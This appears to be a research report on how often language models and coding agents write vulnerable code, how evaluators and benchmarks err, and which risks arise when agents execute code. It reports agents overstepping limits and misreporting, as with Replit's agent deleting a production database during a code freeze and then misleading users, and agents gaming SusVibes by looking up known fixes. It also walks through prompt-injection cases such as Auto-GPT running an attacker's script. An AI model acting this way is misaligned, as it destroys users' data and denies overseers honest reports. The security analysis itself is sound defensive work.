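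The training data for VC-Judge also included 216 hand-labelled programs that models had written for CoV-Eval. Mou and colleagues don't say whether these are the programs used in the test. If they are, the judge was trained on the answers and its 78.2 percent is too high. They also tested it on part of Bhatt and colleagues' benchmark, where it detected between 89 and 100 percent of vulnerable programs, depending on the language, compared with 70 to 88 percent for GPT-4o. These rates don't account for false alarms, so a judge that called every program vulnerable would score 100 percent.

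One task in CoV-Eval asks models whether each of 531 programs is vulnerable, and 477 of them are. Two chat models, Qwen1.5-14B and ChatGLM3-6B, caught every vulnerable program and scored 94.64 on F1, which combines precision and recall. A model that always answered "vulnerable" would get exactly the same score. A test set with so few safe programs can hardly support Mou and colleagues' conclusion that almost all the models do well at detection.

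*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports a more recent comparison that also favours judges. In it, a small trained judge clearly outperformed static tools, including on 142 model-written Python samples with human labels.

Human labels are themselves uncertain. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), two software engineers with seven and eight years' experience independently labelled 50 model-written code samples as secure or not. They agreed on only 33. One considered 30 samples secure and the other only 17. A model judge agreed with each engineer more often than they agreed with each other, matching one on 37 samples and the other on 36. On the 33 samples where the engineers agreed, the judge gave the same label 28 times.

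These results don't show that the judge was better than the engineers, because a judge of middling strictness can agree fairly well with both a lenient reviewer and a strict one without being more accurate than either. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers agreed far more closely, probably because they only had to decide whether one named flaw was present. Microsoft's 19 definitions are broader than a single named flaw but narrower than a general question about security, and the vaguer ones, such as `likely-bugs`, leave more room for disagreement.

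### What happens when researchers run the code

Running the code avoids some of these arguments. Peng and colleagues' CWEval has 119 tasks in five languages, covering 31 kinds of weakness. Each task has separate tests for function and security. The security tests check what the program does rather than how it is written, for example whether it reads memory it shouldn't or lets an attacker's input change the data. Every task comes with a secure solution that passes all the tests and an insecure one that passes only the functional tests, which shows that the tests can distinguish the two. CWEval does not provide an overall error rate for scanners.

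The functional tests matter because code that does nothing is often secure. Peng and colleagues examined CodeLlama 7B, a small code model that other researchers had retrained to write safer code. The retraining team had tested function and security on separate tasks and found that the model became safer without becoming less useful. On CWEval, however, retraining lowered its chance of producing working code in one attempt from 31 to 15 percent, and its chance of producing code that was both working and secure from 14 to 7 percent. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive operations. The defect rate from an evaluator that checks only for flaws would show this as an improvement.

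*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) chose CWEval, which tests code by running it, over benchmarks based on static analysis, partly because static analysis is prone to false alarms. The study still had to make three minor fixes to the tests, so verdicts based on execution can also be wrong.

Running attacks on code can also reveal flaws that scanners miss. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python samples, and neither scanner flagged anything in 654 of them. A judge based on GPT-5.4 nano then examined each of the 654 samples five times and kept a suspected flaw only if it appeared in at least three runs. For each suspected flaw, an agent based on the same model wrote an attack and ran it in an isolated container. The attacks fully or partly succeeded on 95 of the 654 samples, or 14.5 percent. The flaws that the agent often confirmed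 included weak random-number generators, the fault in the shop's password-reset link.

This rate doesn't apply to everyday code, because the samples came from security benchmarks and a collection of deliberately vulnerable programs. Pourleyli and colleagues present it as evidence of what scanners miss on samples like these, and caution that it doesn't establish what would happen with a coding assistant in normal use. The count also omits any flaw the judge failed to suspect, because the agent attacked only suspected flaws. But it includes partial confirmations, and the same model both suspected the flaws and decided whether the attacks had worked.

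### What Microsoft has published about accuracy

Microsoft's transparency note on Foundry's safety evaluations compares human and automated labels. For each type of harmful content, people and the automated annotator rated 500 English texts, 250 generated images and 250 combinations of text and images on a scale from 0 to 7. Microsoft counted how often the ratings matched exactly, within one level or within two. It reports a high rate of approximate matches for sexual and self-harm content, and lower rates for violence and for hate and unfairness.

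None of this measures the accuracy of the code-vulnerability evaluator. The April 2026 version of the note gives no accuracy figure for code vulnerability and does not list it among the risks that users can evaluate. A tolerance of one or two levels also cannot apply to a pass-or-fail verdict on code. Microsoft warns that the evaluations can produce false negatives and false positives because language models are non-deterministic, and it advises against relying on the evaluations alone.

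According to the note, a GPT-4o model does the annotation. If that is also true for code, Mou and colleagues' results are the closest published evidence, and they would suggest few misses and a fair number of false alarms. But they are a weak basis for estimating a hosted service's error rates, because Microsoft's prompt is different and covers 19 subclasses where Mou and colleagues asked about one, and Microsoft may have changed the model. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, so a newer judge might do considerably better.

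### From error rates to a defect rate

An example shows what a team can do once it knows an evaluator's error rates. Suppose a model writes 1,000 snippets, of which 200 are flawed. The evaluator flags 80 percent of the flawed snippets (its recall) and 10 percent of the safe ones (its false-alarm rate).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Safe | 80 | 720 | 800 |
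| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The evaluator flags 240 of the 1,000 snippets, so the measured defect rate is 24 percent. Of the 240 flagged snippets, 160 are actually flawed, which gives a precision of 67 percent. Of the 760 snippets that pass, 40 are flawed, or 5.3 percent.

To recover the true rate, call it *p*, write the measured rate *m* in terms of the recall *r* and the false-alarm rate *f*:

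*m* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

With the numbers above, *p* = (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20, which matches the true rate. The evaluator's errors also shrink the measured differences between models. If a second model's true rate were 10 percent, half the first model's, its measured rate would be 17 percent, compared with 24 percent for the first. A measured rate of 10 percent would be consistent with no flaws.

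The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the evaluator's recall on the shop's code were the 54 percent that Firouzi and Ghafari found for Semgrep, the same measured 24 percent would imply a true rate of 32 percent. The shop should estimate the rates on its own code by having someone label a random sample that includes both passes and failures. Reviewing only the failures would show the evaluator's precision but not the vulnerabilities it missed.

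Precision also depends on how common flaws are. If only 50 of the 1,000 snippets were flawed, the same evaluator would flag 40 of them along with 95 safe ones, and precision would fall from 67 to 30 percent. A precision measured on a benchmark full of vulnerable code will overstate the evaluator's precision on a model that writes mostly safe code.

Suppose an agent runs 50 of the snippets that passed in the original example, each with a 5.3 percent chance of being flawed. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − (1 − 40/760)⁵⁰, or about 93 percent. Even when few of the snippets an evaluator passes are flawed, a long session is then very likely to include at least one that is.

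Flaws in different snippets are probably not independent, though. An agent often reuses its own code, and Pearce and colleagues found that one vulnerable function in the surrounding text could make nearly every completion vulnerable. The evaluator's errors can cluster too, since a scanner that lacks a rule for one version of a flaw will miss every copy. At the extreme, if all 50 snippets shared one pattern, there would be a 5.3 percent chance that all of them were flawed and a 94.7 percent chance that none were. Sessions would average about 2.6 flawed snippets with or without clustering, but with clustering most sessions would contain none and a few would contain many.

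## How often do models and agents write vulnerable code?

In Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), 45 percent of the functions that language models wrote contained a known security flaw. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found vulnerabilities in 79 percent of the working features that one agent added to real software projects. Both groups chose tasks in which flaws were likely, as Pearce and colleagues did when they tested Copilot, so neither figure is the rate for everyday code. The two tests differ in task length, how they detect flaws and how they treat code that doesn't work.

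### Building an exploit test from an old mistake

SusVibes, the benchmark from Zhao and colleagues, tests agents on features that human programmers once implemented with a vulnerability. Its tasks come from open-source Python projects in which someone later found and fixed the vulnerability. For each task, an automated process takes the code from just before the fix and deletes the feature that contained the vulnerability. The agent then has to reimplement the feature.

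One task comes from Wagtail, a system for editing websites. The missing function turns the links in an article into HTML. In simplified form, the agent's version and the project's own fix differ by one call:

```python
link["href"] = props["url"]             # the agent's version
link["href"] = check_url(props["url"])  # the project's fix
```

Both versions pass a functional test that uses an ordinary web address. A security test can instead supply an address that begins with `javascript:`, which makes a browser run the rest of the address as a program. The agent's version copies this address into the page, so anyone with permission to write an article could run a script in an administrator's browser. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote this version through OpenHands, an agent framework that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code.

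Three runs of another agent framework, SWE-Agent, prepare each task. The first chooses which code to delete, which must include every line the fix changed and enough surrounding code to make a whole feature. The second, instructed not to mention security, writes a request for the missing feature. The third checks the fixed code line by line to confirm that the request justifies each part. If the fix does something nobody could infer from the request, the process deletes a larger area of code and tries again.

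The tests come from people. Programmers who fix a vulnerability often add tests for it, and these become the security tests, while the project's older tests become the functional ones. The process then runs both sets on three versions of the code and keeps the task only if the results are as follows:

| Version of the code | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | Fail | Fail |
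| Original, vulnerable feature | Pass | Fail |
| Fixed feature | Pass | Pass |

Tests that meet these conditions may still reject a different fix, as the human-written tests for NocoBase did. *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) describes a task from the template engine Jinja in which the security test expects the error message "Spaces are not allowed". One agent's code rejected the malicious input and some other dangerous input, but failed the test because its error message was worded differently.

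Zhao and colleagues therefore asked five software engineers to review the security tests of the 200 remaining tasks. The engineers judged that about half the tests would accept any secure solution, 44 percent might reject some unusual ones, and 6.5 percent depended on details of the project's own code. They rewrote the tests where they could, which left 186 tasks.

Two sets of results are in circulation, mainly because of this review. The December 2025 preprint used all 200 tasks. According to Compagna, it reported that SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code on 61 percent of them and code that was both working and secure on 10.5 percent (21 tasks). In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, which used 186 tasks, the figures are 57 percent and 11.8 percent (22 tasks). The review therefore hardly changed the finding on security.

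### What the agents achieved on SusVibes

The tasks are large, with a reference solution that changes 175 lines on average in a project of 236,000 lines. Each agent had one attempt at each task, with up to 200 steps in which it could run and revise its code. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of tasks where the code worked, and the second is the percentage where it was also secure.

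| Agent framework | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | 57.0 / 11.8 | 37.1 / 12.9 | 21.5 / 5.4 | 18.3 / 6.5 |
| OpenHands | 53.2 / 11.8 | 50.5 / 10.8 | 36.0 / 9.1 | 19.9 / 8.1 |
| Claude Code | 41.4 / 5.9 | 34.9 / 6.5 | 40.3 / 8.6 | 12.9 / 3.8 |

SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the most working solutions, 106, but 84 of them failed the security tests. Some failures were subtle. For example, the agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a widely used web framework. Its version returned immediately if an account had no usable password, whereas the secure version does a dummy calculation that takes as long as a real check. An attacker who timed the replies could work out which usernames exist.

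These results don't show that agents write less secure code than people. Every task comes from a human mistake, so the original programmers would have scored zero on security. The security tests also mainly check for the historical flaw, so an agent that avoided it may have introduced a different one that no test covers.

Tasks spread over several files were much harder. Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-Agent wrote working, secure code on 20 of the 130 tasks whose reference solution changed one file, but on only 2 of the 56 whose reference solution changed several.

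The agents got these results even though the prompt included instructions to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger hints with SWE-Agent and Claude 4 Sonnet. In the first, the agent read a list of the weakness types in the benchmark and chose the relevant ones before it started coding. In the second, the prompt included the correct weakness type.

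| Hint | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder only | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent chooses the likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Prompt names the right weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

A developer could rarely give the second hint, because it requires knowing the flaw in advance. It gained only six tasks, and part of that gain could be chance. When Compagna ran one agent ten times on the same 20 tasks, the agent's security score ranged from 25 to 35 percent. The first hint made some insecure solutions secure but broke others that had worked. The agent chose about seven types per task and still often left out the right one.

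### Memory errors and web servers

SusVibes starts from the code just before a fix, which may be years after the original mistake. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) went back to the change that introduced the vulnerability, so that the agent would face the same task in the same code as the original programmer. They traced the history of the lines that each fix altered to find suspect changes, then tested each one with a proof of vulnerability, a program that triggers the flaw if it is present. The program had to trigger the flaw in the code just after the change, but not in the code before the change or after the fix.

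Only 254 of 4,993 vulnerabilities passed this check, and further filtering left 105 tasks from 41 projects. The tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds open-source programs malformed input to find crashes, and from ARVO, a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities. All involve memory-safety errors in C or C++ code, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. An attacker can sometimes use such an error to take control of the program.

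An agent's code counts as correct only if it behaves like the human version on every test in the project's own suite. The proof of vulnerability then checks for the old flaw, and Semgrep looks for new ones. SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with correct code on 46.7 percent of the tasks and correct and secure code on 23.8 percent. The average over the main combinations of agent and model was 11.6 percent. The other models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1. All five date from 2025, although the paper appeared at the language-technology conference ACL in July 2026.

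Semgrep was unreliable here too. When Chen and colleagues reviewed 120 pieces of code that it had flagged, about half were harmless and only 11 percent were definitely vulnerable. This has little effect on the overall result, though, because only 4.9 percent of all answers failed on a Semgrep flag alone.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on writing the server side of a web application from a description, with no existing code to fit into. Its 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each in 14 web frameworks across six languages. Security experts wrote attacks for the applications, and the benchmark runs them against the finished server. Because the attacks come from outside the server, the same one can work whatever language the server uses, which would be hard to arrange with a static analyser. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, produced correct and secure code on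 35 percent of the tasks.

Newer models have done better. Compagna quotes BaxBench's public leaderboard from April 2026, where Claude Opus 4.5 in "Thinking" mode scored 56.1 percent without any security reminder. When the prompt named the flaws to avoid, the score rose to 68.6 percent, a much larger gain than a similar hint produced on SusVibes with an older model.

### Veracode's short tasks

Veracode has run the same test on more than 150 models since 2025. The test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four kinds of flaw. Each task gives the model a comment that describes a function and asks it to complete the code. Veracode then checks the code with its own static analyser, but the update doesn't include the analyser's error rate. Veracode sells security testing and recommends mandatory static analysis in the update, so it has a commercial interest in a worrying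 result.

The update covers models including GPT-5.1 and 5.2, Gemini 3, and Claude 4.5 and 4.6. Across all models and tasks, 55 percent of the answers passed. This average hides a sharp split between the kinds of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| Weak cryptographic algorithm | 86% |
| SQL injection | 82% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% |
| Log injection | 13% |

Log injection means writing a visitor's text into a log without removing line breaks, which lets the visitor forge entries. Veracode would have reported a pass rate of about 84 percent if it had tested only the first two kinds of flaw, and 14 percent if it had tested only the last two. The overall pass rate therefore depends heavily on which flaws are tested. An online shop that cares most about SQL injection would learn more from the second row than from the average.

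The figures are also not quite consistent. Because the tasks are evenly divided, the average over the four kinds of flaw (49 percent), the average over the four languages (51.5 percent) and the overall rate (55 percent) should match. Veracode doesn't explain the difference, but the figures may cover different sets of models or leave out different answers.

Veracode's main claim is that the syntax of model-written code has become almost perfect while its security has stayed roughly flat. But it makes an exception for GPT-5 models with extended reasoning, which passed its security tests 70 to 72 percent of the time. This substantial improvement weakens Veracode's argument that current language models have a fundamental limit in writing secure code.

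### Models released in 2026

Most results for newer models come from Endor Labs, another company that sells security tools for code. It runs SusVibes on these models and publishes a leaderboard, the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. Compagna's April 2026 report for the company covered 13 agent-model pairs. It used the older set of 200 tasks but left out 21 whose security tests were too strict, so its scores are not directly comparable with the published ones. The leaderboard later added GPT-5.5.

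| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 7.8% | Compagna |
| Cursor with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.7% | 13.4% | Compagna |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 17.3% | Compagna |
| Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | Endor Labs |

The highest score found for a named model is 29.0 percent, for Claude Fable 5 in Cursor. The figure is second-hand, from Uvik's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a vendor's copy of the leaderboard, which also lists GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at 23.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code at 19.6 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 has since moved into first place, according to Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 Takes the Top Spot*.

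All these scores are provisional, because the fixes that SusVibes tests for are public and capable agents look them up. In Compagna's early runs, SWE-Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the known fix in the project's version history on 163 of 200 tasks. Its security score was 64 percent with those answers included and 1.5 percent with them counted as failures. The lower score isn't a fair measure either, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without looking up the fix. After Compagna blocked access to the history and added explicit prohibitions to the prompt, the problem nearly disappeared from the results.

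In April, Haynes (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records*, reported that the model, running in Cursor, wrote working code on 91.1 percent of tasks and secure code on 22.9 percent. Endor Labs' *Recall, Not Reasoning* then described scoring errors and further kinds of cheating that the earlier checks had missed. After the re-evaluation, the highest score for working code on the leaderboard was 84.9 percent, while the security score of Codex with GPT-5.4 rose from 17.3 to 21.8 percent, or about eight more tasks. These changes are as large as many of the gaps between models.

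Security scores on SusVibes seem to be rising, from about 12 percent for the best 2025 models to between 20 and 30 percent. It is hard to know how much of this comes from better programming, since newer models may have seen the fixes in their training data. Endor Labs counts reproducing a fix from memory as cheating, but this can leave no trace in the logs. A company could avoid this problem by building similar tasks from fixes in its own private code.

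### Why the rates differ

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 56.1 percent on BaxBench but 10.1 percent on SusVibes, where Compagna ran it in Claude Code. The model is the same apart from its settings, so most of the gap must come from the tests. Compagna attributes the gap to the difference between writing new code in an empty folder, as in BaxBench, and fitting a change into a large existing project, as in SusVibes. In an existing project, the safe solution may depend on a function like Wagtail's `check_url`, which the agent has to find first. SusVibes also covers 79 types of weakness, compared with 13 in BaxBench.

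The programming language matters too. In Veracode's tests, models passed 62 percent of the time in Python and 29 percent in Java. Veracode hypothesizes that models do worse in Java because they learned from a lot of old Java code. The memory errors in SecureVibeBench rarely occur in ordinary Python or Java, so its rates are a poor guide to how often models write vulnerable code for websites in either language.

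Web frameworks can also provide secure defaults. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 build the same web application several times, and ran 33 exploit tests on the results. They concluded that the scores depended mostly on the framework.

The largest difference may be in how each test counts code that doesn't work. Of the 186 answers from SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, 80 didn't work, 84 worked but were insecure, and 22 were both working and secure. Three people could describe this run in three ways:

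- The agent succeeded on 12 percent of the tasks (22 of 186).
- 21 percent of its working code was secure (22 of 106).
- If a scanner caught all 84 insecure answers and found nothing in the 80 broken ones, 55 percent of the answers would pass (102 of 186).

The last figure matches Veracode's by coincidence, but Veracode does count this way, since it checks syntax and security without testing whether the code works. Microsoft's evaluator doesn't test this either, so both can count broken code as safe, as in the case of the retrained CodeLlama.

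The opposite mistake is to treat every failure as a vulnerability. Only 17.3 percent of the solutions from Codex with GPT-5.4 worked and passed the security tests, and Compagna writes that it leaves roughly nine in ten solutions vulnerable. But 37.4 percent of its solutions didn't work, and a team that runs its functional tests would have rejected those. About 45 percent of all solutions worked but failed the security tests, which is 72 percent of the working ones.

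## Which risks arise when an agent can run code?

When an agent runs its own code, a script can do damage even if it has none of the flaws that SusVibes or Veracode test for. A correct program may be run on the wrong records, or a script that is harmless in itself may install harmful software. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, covers these risks in two lists. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) developed with more than 100 experts and published in December, deals with models that act through tools. The Top 10 for LLM Applications, which OWASP (2026) updated in August, deals mainly with language models as components of other software.

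The entry in the agentic list closest to the subject is ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the list's leaders, describes it as unsafe code generation, deserialisation or shell execution triggered by crafted prompts or poisoned inputs. The slides use the release candidate's wording, so the final text may differ slightly. ASI05 doesn't cover every way running code can do harm, and the table gives the nearest entries for seven of them.

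| Risk | Agentic list, December 2025 | Language-model list, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions that lead to execution | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack, ASI05 | 1. Prompt Injection |
| Tools that execute the model's text | ASI05 | 10. Improper Output Handling |
| Harmful commands run by mistake or on request | ASI10 Rogue Agents | 3. Excessive Agency |
| Malicious or invented packages | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | 4. Supply Chain |
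| Chains of permitted tools | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | 3. Excessive Agency |
| Escape from the sandbox | ASI05 | No separate entry |
| Resource exhaustion | No separate entry | 6. Unbounded Consumption |

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

A prompt injection can reach the agent through a web page, an email or a comment on an order. If the model treats it as an instruction, the resulting tool call runs with the agent's permissions, so the attacker needs no password and no access to the machine.

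Sotiropoulos gives an example from the security firm Positive Security involving Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent. A user gave the agent a routine task that took it to a web page that an attacker controlled. The page contained an instruction to download and run a script, and the agent followed it.

Developers can't fix this the way they fix `find_orders`, because a model receives the manager's request and the customer's comment as a single stream of text. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted by ReversingLabs, says that models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, so every countermeasure makes an attack less likely but none rules it out.

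The damage depends on what the agent can reach. An injected comment can do little through an agent that only reads orders and replies to the manager. If the same agent has a shell and the shop's database password, the comment's author could do anything the agent's account can.

### Tools that execute the model's text

Some applications run the model's output as code even though the developer only wanted an answer. Suppose the online shop uses a model to work out prices from customers' questions:

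```python
answer = ask_model("Work out the price of: " + question)
total = eval(answer)     # runs whatever the model wrote
total = Decimal(answer)  # accepts only a number
```

Python's `eval` evaluates text as code. If a customer asks the price of three lamps, the model may answer `3 * 19.99`, and `eval` does the multiplication. But a customer who can get the model to answer with other code can run that code on the shop's server. Replacing `eval` with `Decimal` fixes this but is slightly less convenient, because `Decimal` rejects `3 * 19.99` and the shop has to do the multiplication elsewhere.

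NVIDIA's team for testing AI systems lists running model output through `eval` or the similar function `exec` among its most serious and recurring findings. The team reports that developers often introduce these functions to draw charts, then sometimes extend them to other jobs such as arithmetic. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* gives the same fault as its first example, along with model output passed straight to a system shell. It also covers file paths built from model output, which can lead to path injection like that in the shop's invoice page. OWASP adds that the impact grows when the application gives the model more privileges than its users are meant to have.

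A deserialiser can cause the same problem less visibly. It turns stored text or bytes back into objects that a program can use, and some formats, including Python's `pickle`, can run code as they load. An agent might save its notes in such a format in one session and load them in the next. An attacker who can change the saved file can add code that runs when the agent loads it, perhaps days later, even if the agent never calls a shell.

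PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI05*, a vendor's summary, describes ASI05 as an extension of Prompt Injection and Improper Output Handling. The two often occur together. Injection lets an attacker influence the model's text, and careless handling of that text lets the attacker execute code.

### Three flaws in agent products

Official vulnerability records show that such faults have reached widely used products. Unlike a CWE number, the CVE number on each record identifies one flaw in a particular product. Severity scores run from 0 to 10.

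| Product and record | Kind of flaw | Consequence | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | Code injection with no login check | Anyone who can reach the server can run code on it | 9.8 | Version 1.3.0 |
| GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio, CVE-2025-53773 | Command injection | An attacker's code runs on the programmer's machine | 7.8 | Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14.12 |
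| Copilot Chat for Visual Studio Code, CVE-2025-62222 | Command injection | An attacker can execute code over a network | 8.8 | Official update |

*U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2025) describes Langflow as a popular tool for building agents. Langflow's server had a flaw in the part that was supposed to validate code. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, classes the weakness as missing authentication and lists exploitation as active. The American cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 5 May 2025 and set a deadline of 26 May for action (GCVE, *FKIE_CVE-2025-3248*, 2025). An attacker could send code directly to the server without fooling a model, so a company could test its agent's model thoroughly and still miss this flaw.

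The Visual Studio flaw could be exploited only if the user triggered the attacker's payload. Microsoft explains in its advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *MSRC_CVE-2025-53773* (2025), that "remote" in the flaw's title refers to the attacker's location, while the attack takes place on the local machine. Microsoft knew of no exploitation when it released the fix in August 2025.

The advisory describes command injection and does not mention prompt injection. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-32853* (2025) states that prompt injection can trigger the flaw and that, in some cases, the result could spread from machine to machine. This account is credible because the official record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), links to an article on the website of Johann Rehberger, a researcher Microsoft credits. The article's URL describes the flaw as remote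 code execution through prompt injection.

The Copilot Chat flaw scores a full point higher than the Visual Studio flaw only because it can be attacked over a network. According to STAR Labs' *Visual Studio Code CoPilot Chat Extension* (2025), its possible effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability are all high, as they are for the Visual Studio flaw. Here too, the user has to take some action, and Microsoft knew of no exploitation.

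### Harmful commands without an attacker

An agent can also do serious damage when everyone involved means well. Suppose the shop's manager asks for duplicate orders to go, and the agent runs this SQL:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders WHERE id NOT IN
  (SELECT MIN(id) FROM orders GROUP BY customer, item);
```

The command groups the orders by customer and item, keeps the oldest in each group and deletes the rest. This removes duplicate orders caused by accidental double clicks, but it also removes Maria's order for a second lamp, which she placed two years after the first. The SQL is valid, but the agent wrongly treats every repeat order of an item as a duplicate.

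Sotiropoulos describes a real incident in which Replit's coding agent invented a maintenance task, ran a command that deleted a production database, and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* appears to describe the same incident and adds that it happened during an explicit code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the system. The agent could evidently still make changes despite the instruction not to. Sotiropoulos classifies the case under Rogue Agents, although the harm began with an ordinary database command.

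In other cases a user asks for the harmful command, knowingly or not. Someone may paste a script from a forum and ask the agent to run it, or ask for malicious software. The agent's last chance to prevent harm is to recognise the danger and refuse.

### RedCode, an early test of refusal

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents would refuse in 25 risky scenarios. Twelve came from earlier work on agent safety and include deleting important files and installing an unofficial copy of a popular package. The other 13 came from Python examples in the CWE catalogue and include weak programming practices such as unsafe deserialisation. The researchers collected 30 Python snippets for each scenario and translated the snippets for 20 of the scenarios into Bash, a common shell language. Each snippet also appears as a short summary and a step-by-step description in English, which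 makes 3 × (750 + 600) = 4,050 test cases.

The agents worked in Docker containers, a type of sandbox, with real files, processes and test websites. A script written for each case then checked the result. If the task was to delete the system's list of user accounts, the script checked whether the file was still in the container. It then recorded whether the agent had refused, tried and failed, or carried out the attack. This is more reliable than asking a model judge to read the agent's log, because an agent may claim to have deleted a file that is still there.

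Guo and colleagues tested 19 combinations of model and agent framework, and found low refusal rates and high attack success overall. The agents refused dangerous operations on files and the operating system more often than they refused to run code with technical flaws. They refused requests in English less often than the same requests in code, and Bash code less often than Python code. The English result is the most worrying for ordinary use, since most people instruct agents in English and injected instructions can also be in English.

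The low refusal rate for flawed code is harder to interpret. In one scenario, the program has no default case, so it has no instruction for handling unexpected values. Running such a program in a container usually harms nobody, and a programmer may want to run it to find the bug. Guo and colleagues point out that this kind of code could become dangerous in a real system, for example if a weak encryption program were used to protect passwords. But that risk comes from deploying the code, and counting each run as a successful attack makes the agents look more dangerous than they were.

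Some refusals also depended on clues in the test websites' addresses, which contained words such as "dangerous" and "malicious" that a real attacker would be unlikely to use. The GPT-4 agent was relatively good at refusing to visit these sites. When the researchers used random characters instead, refusals fell and more attacks succeeded.

A second part of RedCode contains 160 prompts that directly request malicious software and are written as unfinished Python functions. All nine models refused less often when they worked as agents than when they answered directly. GPT-3.5's refusal rate fell from 87.5 to 30.6 percent, while Claude Opus still refused 96.9 percent of the time. However, the agents could see the score and comments from the model that judged their code and revise the code in response. This feedback, which ordinary agents don't get, probably explains some of the difference.

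These results are from 2024, and none of the models is current. Later researchers have kept the scenarios but changed the attacks. *RedCodeAgent* (2025) uses an automated attacker on 27 scenarios and reports high attack success and low refusal rates across several coding agents. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) has more than 120 malicious coding tasks in nine risk categories. It tests direct requests from a malicious user and indirect attacks, whereas RedCode's cases put the risky request to the agent directly.

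DTap also includes 330 harmless tasks, which matter because an agent that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. *ORBIT* (2026) makes a similar comparison for groups of cooperating agents. It tests the same defences on RedCode's requests for malicious software and on about 1,000 legitimate programming tasks, to show how much useful work a defence prevents.

ASSE-Safety is the more relevant successor for accidents like the deleted lamp order. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) describes it as a test of unintended harm caused by a lack of ability or a design flaw, with no attacker involved. A high refusal rate on malicious requests wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because the request to remove duplicates was reasonable.

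### Malicious and invented packages

Most programs use packages, which are software that other people have written and published. When an agent needs a package, it can run a command to install it, and some packages run their own code during installation. A harmful package can therefore take effect before the agent's script starts.

An agent may install malware because the model invented a package name. The model may write `import` followed by a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist, which normally only causes an error. But if an attacker has noticed that models tend to suggest this name and has published malware under it, the agent installs the malware. OWASP includes invented packages among its example attack scenarios and cites a press report of developers downloading them. A developer who installs packages by hand has a chance to notice an unfamiliar name, whereas an agent may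 go from suggestion to installation within seconds.

Real packages can be dangerous too, and agents rely on more kinds of outside components than ordinary programs do. Sotiropoulos lists third-party tools, collections of prompts, extensions and other agents, which an agent may load while working. In one of his examples, an attacker makes a tool for the code-hosting site GitHub return text that suggests further steps. The agent treats these steps as part of its job and carries them out with its own credentials. Because the attack is a prompt injection delivered through the tool's output, scanning the tool for malicious code might find nothing.

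Extensions can carry harmful instructions to many users at once. According to Cycode, a hijacked pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) put data-wiping instructions into Amazon's AI coding extension, which went to nearly a million developers. That number doesn't show how many people lost data.

### Permitted tools in a harmful order

An agent can produce a result that nobody would have permitted, even if it has permission for every step. Suppose the shop's agent can read orders, create files and send email, which are all reasonable permissions for an assistant that prepares reports. An injected instruction can make the agent use all three to send the customer list to an outsider.

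Sotiropoulos gives a similar example with a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker gets the agent to treat valid records as old, so it deletes them and then uses its permitted email tool to send out the summary and the affected data. He stresses that the whole chain stays within policy.

Approving tools one at a time leaves many combinations unexamined. Ten tools allow 1,000 different sequences of three calls. Most are harmless, and whether a sequence is dangerous often depends on the data it handles. For example, an agent can use the same email tool in the same way to send last month's sales total or every customer's address.

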